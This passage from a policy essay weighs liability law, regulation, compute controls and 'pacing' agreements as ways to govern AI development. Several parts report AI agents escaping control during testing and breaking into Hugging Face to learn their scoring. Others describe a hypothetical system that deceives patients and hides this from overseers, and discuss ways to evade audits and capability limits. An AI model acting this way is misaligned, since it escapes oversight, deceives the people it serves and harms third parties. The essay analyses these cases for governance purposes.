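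Courts can hold a company liable even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a US appeals court still held the tugs' owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts could likewise hold AI companies liable for testing too little, even if competition had driven them all to the same low level of testing.

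Regulation, liability and standards can all pass Test B because they change what a board wants to order. They do less for Test A. A firm that fears a lawsuit will want agents that follow instructions and keep good logs, but somebody still has to build those agents.

### Harm without carelessness

Under *negligence*, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under *strict liability* it pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand and rubble from dynamite that hits a passer-by. The tiger's owner and the blaster must pay no matter what precautions they took, because both activities count as abnormally dangerous in law. Weil wants the law to treat the development of the most advanced AI in the same way.

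Negligence law fits badly when everyone did roughly what they were supposed to do. The person who sues has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that, under current US law, not building or deploying the system does not count as one. If a chain of agents from three companies wipes a customer's records, and each company tested its agent in the usual way, the customer may have a real loss and nobody careless to blame.

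The step is even harder to identify when nobody knows precisely why a model acted as it did, which is often the case with generative AI, according to the National Law Review. This lack of understanding also weakens strict product liability, which requires a defect. A common test for a defect is whether a feasible alternative design would have been safer, and developers may argue that no specific piece of programming produced the harmful output. Liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the form of strict liability Weil proposes, requires no defect.

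Under a negligence rule, firms do too much of a dangerous activity even when a court can define reasonable care perfectly. In *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell compared this rule with one that makes firms pay for the harm they cause even when they are careful. A firm that pays only when it is careless can ignore the accidents that happen despite its care. Suppose a careful firm could earn 5 by deploying more agents, but the agents would cause expected harm of 8 even with every reasonable precaution. The firm would deploy them under negligence because it would not have to pay for that harm. Under strict liability it would lose 3, so it would wait until it found a safer way.

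In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) regards this search for safer methods as an important advantage, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable. Negligence law rewards only established precautions. If Uber's engineers sincerely believed that turning off hard braking was safer, strict liability would at least have given the company a reason to find out whether they were right.

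Three writers on AI policy, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, worry that strict liability could hinder innovation and want lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages a project only if its risks exceed its expected benefits. But a firm counts only the benefits it can charge for. A model that helps thousands of researchers who never pay for it might be worth building even if its developer would lose money under strict liability. Weil accepts that such benefits exist and would reward them with subsidies, so the reply depends on how well those subsidies work.

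### Firms that escape or cannot pay

Liability deters a firm only as much as the firm expects to pay. If courts hold it liable half the time, harm of 8 costs it 4 on average. Going fast against a careful rival then earns 14 − 4 = 10, the same as being careful. To restore the full incentive, damages $D$ must equal the harm $H$ divided by the chance $p$ that a court holds the firm liable:

$$D = \frac{H}{p} = \frac{8}{0.5} = 16$$

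This is the main economic argument for *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Agent identity and reliable logs would reduce that chance. If they raised $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8, damages of 10 would be enough. A delegation remedy would therefore make this coordination remedy easier to apply.

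The rule fails when the firm can't pay the full award. A firm with assets of 5 can lose at most 5, so with $p$ at one half its expected loss is 2.5. Going fast then earns 11.5 against a careful rival and 3.5 against a fast one, compared with 10 and 3 for being careful, so each firm again does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*. Leading AI companies are rich, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt any of them, and any harm beyond that point would cost them nothing more.

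Firms that couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause won't necessarily insure against it. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward damage that this person couldn't have paid for anyway, so they may rationally buy less cover or none.

Liability is also hard to assign when a harm has many contributing causes. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In Critch and Russell's story about predicted arrests, each employer could answer that the others would have turned the applicant away too. Weil, a leading advocate of AI liability, gives an example from the AI race. Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and come closer to the frontier, and OpenAI hurries in response and releases a system that causes harm. Weil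 thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. The example fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of structural risk almost exactly, and Weil concedes that liability cannot address it.

Liability can also fail when harm appears late, because the company may have closed or the legal time limit may have passed. The European Union's new rules on product liability normally end a producer's liability ten years after the sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. Managers deciding whether to release a product may give little weight to claims that could come decades later.

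Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* uses four factors to work out when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these factors conflict. Companies know more about their systems than any agency does, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe and might escape suit for harm with many causes, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) presents a model in which neither tool reduces risk enough by itself. A sensible combination would require the precautions a regulator can identify and leave the firm liable for what the regulator missed.

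### Charging for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making companies pay for risking catastrophes, even when none happened. After a catastrophe, nobody could collect the damages. But if a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, its developer still has money, and a court could charge the developer for the risk it took.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and pressuring them, and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 patients, and a court awards each of them $100,000 in compensation, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the patients as punitive damages, so each receives another $20 million.

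Existing US law is an obstacle to this use of punitive damages, which generally require malice or recklessness. Calandrillo (2012) argues that this requirement has no economic justification, since the purpose of the damages is to make up for the times a defendant escapes liability, but courts still apply it. The award in the example is also 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks change is more likely to come from legislation than from court decisions.

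Estimating the chance of catastrophe may be the bigger problem. If the jury puts it at 0.02%, the punitive award falls to $200 million, and at 2% it rises to $20 billion. Nobody has a good method for choosing among these numbers. Weil answers that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict to be, and have to make it earlier, before the system has failed in a way that helps them judge the risk. That is fair, although a regulator can require a precaution without calculating the exact chance of the harm it is meant to prevent.

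*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that small harms which reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and doubts that such an indirect signal would make companies more careful. A company might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this danger, and would therefore base punitive damages on how much the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. If companies expect no near misses, the scheme gives them little reason to change.

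To deal with companies that ignore the remote prospect of a lawsuit, Weil would require liability insurance that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk could not deploy the system. This would give a second, more cautious party a say in deployment. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken incentives when they can't. An insurer of AI would therefore need access to a company's tests and incident records. Existing policies probably do little to make developers more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect current policies, including those written before insurers had thought much about AI, to cover most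 or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far.

Liability rules for nuclear power are another model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that developers alone should be strictly liable for a narrow class of AI catastrophes, up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves, with compulsory insurance. The cap makes the risk insurable. Beyond it, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. Weil rejects the nuclear model because a cap leaves the public with the worst losses, which are the ones developers most need to consider. The disagreement comes down to whether a government could price the risk accurately. If it could, the fee would serve the same purpose as Weil's punitive damages with far less litigation. If it charged every developer the same fee, it would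 be subsidising the reckless ones.

### Whom to hold responsible

A court or legislature must also decide which parties should pay. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, and saw each other's reasons before revising their answers. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This supports aiming the rules at developers more than at users, whom the experts considered among the most vulnerable. But the study defined responsibility as a mixture of who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen, so a high rating does not show that the experts favored strict liability.

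The experts also rated competition as the most severe risk, tied with dangerous AI capabilities at 3.49 on a five-point scale. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, only five of the 24 risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing one, and competition was not among them. The experts apparently think policy can reduce the risk from a race, although these are opinions about hypothetical measures.

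Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that holding humans responsible will not be enough. They imagine a legal system in which only Walmart could be liable when one of its employees committed murder. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but the employee can prevent the murder most easily. Similarly, even a careful user cannot watch every decision an AI agent makes, and close supervision would defeat much of the purpose of using one.

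Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate, which an AI manager could share with subordinate agents in limited form. The certificate would tie each action to the A-corp and so to its identifiable human owners. They call this link *thin* identity.

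*Thick* identity means picking out a stable actor with coherent goals, which is difficult when agents copy, merge and vanish. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to produce such actors without anyone designing them. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. Its managers would therefore give powerful certificates only to agents that shared their goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources. If a court fined an A-corp, the systems best placed to prevent the harm would have less money to pursue their goals.

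The argument for A-corps works only if agents need what a court can take away. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how OpenAI would score them, and they relied partly on other people's computers. An A-corp could also have too little money to pay damages. An owner might split a risky business among a hundred A-corps with almost nothing in their accounts, and under the proposal the owner would be liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Minimum assets or compulsory insurance would make this harder. Because agents' owners often benefit from being hard to trace, Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough of them to adopt A-corps voluntarily.

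### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in setting common minimum standards. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, does not cover these duties.

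The Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of such models from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. A voluntary code of practice helps define compliance until formal standards exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

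Europe's liability law is less complete. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made negligence easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a link between a firm's fault and an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

A revised product liability directive did pass, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products sold after that date, treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes producers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. But only individuals can claim, not businesses, and a producer can normally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available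 at the time. AI developers don't fully understand their own systems, so this defence may bring back much of the dispute over carelessness that strict liability was supposed to remove.

US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

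These laws mainly enforce promises that companies write for themselves. A company under pressure from its rivals can comply with SB 53 by promising less, as long as its plan covers the required topics. California's fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation, while a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million under the EU's AI Act.

Federal policy has mostly worked against state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, but it can make companies and legislators unsure how long the law will last.

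### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares.

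The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. These allegations describe negligence, and in places recklessness, although the state formally claims neither. The state is therefore not asking for strict liability, the rule for activities such as blasting with dynamite, under which OpenAI would have to pay however careful it had been. California courts can find a business practice unlawful or unfair without proof that the company meant any harm.

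Other plaintiffs have claimed both negligence and strict liability. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes claims for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *Now Everyone Is Holding the Grenade* (2026). A private suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), combines strict product liability with negligence. Product liability is harder to apply to the Hugging Face incident, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing, not selling.

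California has a fairly good case for foreseeability if its allegations hold up. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A company that has lost control of agents dozens of times should expect it to happen again. But any incidents after July would not show what OpenAI could have foreseen before the attack.

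The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misled customer would produce a much larger sum, but the orders probably matter more than the penalties.

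An order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson objected to the company being singled out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct but a good argument for a rule that covers every developer. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued five developers under the same state law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

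### Capture, delay and flight

Regulators depend on the companies they regulate for much of what they know about AI, so companies have a good chance of shaping the rules. A large developer might favour a standard built around tests that it already runs and smaller rivals can't afford. Liability offers some protection against this *regulatory capture*, because a court can still find that an industry's standard was too low, as one did with the tugboats. But companies can also lobby against liability, and a law that shielded any firm that followed the official standard would make control of that standard much more valuable.

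Rules also tend to arrive late. Weil doubts that agencies can keep up with the companies, and thinks prescriptive rules suit established precautions better than new ones. The delay in Europe's technical standards supports his doubt. But lawsuits are slow too, and Weil agrees that judges may take too long to establish strict liability case by case. A statute could announce the liability in advance, and companies change their decisions when they expect to pay. Legislators can also require a result by regulation, such as containing agents during tests, and let the technical standards for achieving it change more often.

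How much regulation burdens small firms depends partly on how it is designed. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Compulsory insurance or minimum assets could keep small firms out of the market, which Shavell counts as a drawback when their activity would have been worthwhile. But small firms are also the least able to pay for a disaster. If a small firm can build a dangerous system, exempting it because of its revenue leaves the risk the law was meant to control. Weil's insurance requirement avoids this problem because it is based on what a system can do.

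Companies might also move to wherever the law is most lenient. Arbel and colleagues consider this worry about businesses run by algorithms, which the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning. They reply that governments can set conditions on things a company cannot easily do without, such as access to American customers and computing power. The EU's Act already works this way, since it covers models sold in the Union wherever the developer is based. This restrains a company that needs those customers, but does little about a laboratory abroad that keeps its best models for its own use, or a foreign government that builds its own models. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's damages awards, but doubts that it is feasible.

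## Control of computing power, and agreements between firms and states

A laboratory abroad can ignore American courts and do without European customers, but it can't train a leading AI model without thousands of specialised chips. *Compute governance* means using control over those chips and the data centres that hold them to observe or limit AI development.

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for controlling computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI developers need chips, data and algorithms. Large collections of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw as much power as a town, while anyone can copy data and algorithms and hide them on a hard drive. Officials can also count chips. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, but nobody can withhold a published algorithm. Few companies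 can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Sastry and colleagues wanted controls to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

Chip controls pass Test B because a board that can't get the chips can't order the training run, however obedient its systems are. They fail Test A because having fewer chips does not make a system follow its principal's wishes.

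### Counting operations

Regulators usually measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

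A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. This is above the line of $10^{25}$ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most powerful class, and below the $10^{26}$ at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. To reach California's line with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

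A run of this size is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, manages roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 2,850 years to finish the run. A developer with 16,000 of them would finish in 65 days, in a building that draws more than 20 megawatts. Newer chips are faster, so the building could be smaller, but it would still be large.

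However, the count is a poor guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match the example model with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up, they burden smaller and smaller developers.

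The formula also leaves out computing used after training. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If 1,200 agents, about as many as shared the message board in the Hugging Face incident, each processed 10 million tokens with the example model, they would need just under $10^{22}$ operations, about 1/3,750 of the training run. A regulator who watches only for large runs would miss these agents, and would also miss many small agents that interact badly, as the trading algorithms did in the flash crash. Agent identity and logs are more useful in these cases, because the harm depends on what each agent did and hardly at all on how much computing it used.

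Chip controls also cannot recall a model once its developer has published the parameters. A single server with eight H100s can run a model with 400 billion parameters.

### From reports to inspections

The least demanding tool is a duty to report. In 2023 President Biden ordered US developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act still requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the Act's computing threshold. A report contains what a firm chooses to disclose, so it helps most with firms that intend to comply.

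Export controls limit how many chips a country can buy. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Officials can check a shipment at the border, but they can't easily track chips that a buyer resells or stop a Chinese firm from renting chips in a third country. The controls also change with political decisions. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which earlier rules had barred.

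Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States still has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research itself, extra chips work like extra researchers. Parrack concludes that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. Suppose Chinese developers devote 66% of their computing power to making models more capable, and American developers cut their share to 20%. If China's total is one unit, the Americans would still use 1.8 units for this, against China's 0.66. But if three equal American firms divided the 1.8 between them while China pooled its chips, each firm would have only 0.6. Parrack considers this objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail.

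*Location checks* could make smuggling harder. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check would show roughly where the chip is, but not who is using it or for what. If a chip stops replying, its owner may have moved it or just unplugged it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips for location checks. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports it and two other chip bills, Match and AI Overwatch.

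Manufacturers could also build limits into the chips. A chip might stop working unless its maker renews a licence, or be unable to connect to more than a certain number of others, which would make large training runs impractical. Such limits could prevent a forbidden run, whereas location checks and reports can only reveal one. But a state that holds the chips can try to disable the limits, and the millions of chips already sold don't have them. Buyers may also distrust a chip that a foreign company can switch off.

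Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the power bill with what the owner says the chips were doing. These checks establish how much computing capacity there is, but inspectors need a firm's own records to find out how the firm used it.

### Where the chips' time goes

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule about the speed of AI development needs verified records of how firms allocate their computing power. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to slow down. A firm can evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. If a law forbade a firm to use a new model in its own research for 60 days, an auditor would have to know what every chip was doing. That includes chips said to be serving customers, because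 the firm could do its research through the same service its customers use.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the records would work. A company logs each job with the chip-hours it took, who ran it, and the code, data or model involved. Software and staff then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, checking for misuse, and research that makes models more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In one hypothetical example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The chips keep earning money, so the company loses less than if it switched them off.

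The published report would also describe some randomly chosen projects that the company says are not capabilities research. Dean and Larsen suggest 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the company has mislabelled a tenth of the computing used for these projects, the chance that all 30 are correctly labelled is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If it has mislabelled a fiftieth, the chance is about 55%. Random checks are much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating, and they work only if the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary between capabilities research and other work is hard to define.

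They also think their basic scheme would fail under serious pressure to cheat, and propose stricter audits that could limit the error to about 6%. If a company could hide 6% of all its computing, a 15% cap would in effect be a 21% cap. To penalize false reports, Dean and Larsen would first put the reports into the safety plans that SB 53 requires, and later into companies' financial disclosures, where misleading investors can bring heavy liability.

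### What Anthropic has promised

Staff at AI companies have asked for tools of this kind. In July 2026, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. *Pacing* has since become the usual word for deliberately slowing progress without stopping it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve, which lets opponents attack plans that no one advocates and supporters claim benefits that no mechanism would deliver.

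Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is the most detailed plan from a company leader. Amodei wants US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. *Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei fears *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system builds a better successor without people understanding or directing the process.

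Until Congress acts, the plan binds only Anthropic, which follows it voluntarily. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. (*Pretraining* is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

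The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research, which two groups of writers have used to estimate what such waits would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays for two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give the delay to superintelligence:

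| Waiting period after each new model | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The six-week postponement achieves even less because the company's other research continues. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the true figure may be a little higher. By contrast, in the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on computing for capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid AI progress by about a year. They doubt that even a year would be enough.

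All these figures rest on one forecasting group's assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the estimated number of days, because slowing one training run leaves the rest of a company's research untouched, whereas a cap slows all of it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near a cliff, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85 km/h.

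Outsiders also can't easily check the postponement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question, but the only penalty for a breach would still be damage to Anthropic's reputation. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to bank regulators, because banks listen to regulators out of concern that the government will punish them if they don't.

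Amodei expects rivals to adopt responsible practices voluntarily. When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. This could work for practices that are a small burden compared with the value of good staff, but is less likely to work for a pause that makes a company lose its lead. Amodei also concedes that a company does most to improve its rivals' practices when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

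### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a response also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

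A limit needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$, then over $T$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Companies would promise not to go below a certain value until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity would reflect gains from more efficient training. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that this gives competitors a clearer view of where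 OpenAI stands.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures for *pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

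Kaplan also fears that the limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies could also cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. Three members of the AI Futures Project give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would meet any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

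Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. They want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal lacks. They also warn of an *overhang*. If companies stop training larger models but keep discovering better methods, a company that breaks the agreement can use all those discoveries at once. The gain from a breach therefore grows the longer the agreement lasts, while the threat of retaliation stays about the same. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

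In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a much looser, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, nobody is required to punish a breach that the auditors find.

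### When slowing down looks like a cartel

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A company may decide on its own to delay releasing a product, but if it agrees with its rivals that they will all delay, customers may be able to sue.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the firms' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

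The legal risk may explain why Pachocki, in Kaplan's description, suggested that each laboratory adopt the common limits individually. Separate promises are legally safer than a joint one but weaker in practice. To hold firms to a slower pace, an agreement would need them to monitor each other and punish any firm that broke the agreement, as cartels do. Customers have some reason for suspicion, because companies that release fewer models can charge more for them and could use safety as an excuse.

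Legislation avoids most of this problem. If Congress set the waiting period, companies that observed it would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and an official would decide whether the benefits of the delay outweighed the harm to customers. A guidance letter or a waiver would let companies talk to each other but would not require any of them to keep a promise.

### What governments have agreed

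Supporters of pacing disagree about how much the United States needs China's cooperation. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. Amodei himself says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland would pause research at once, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The two mainly disagree about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe, which nobody knows.

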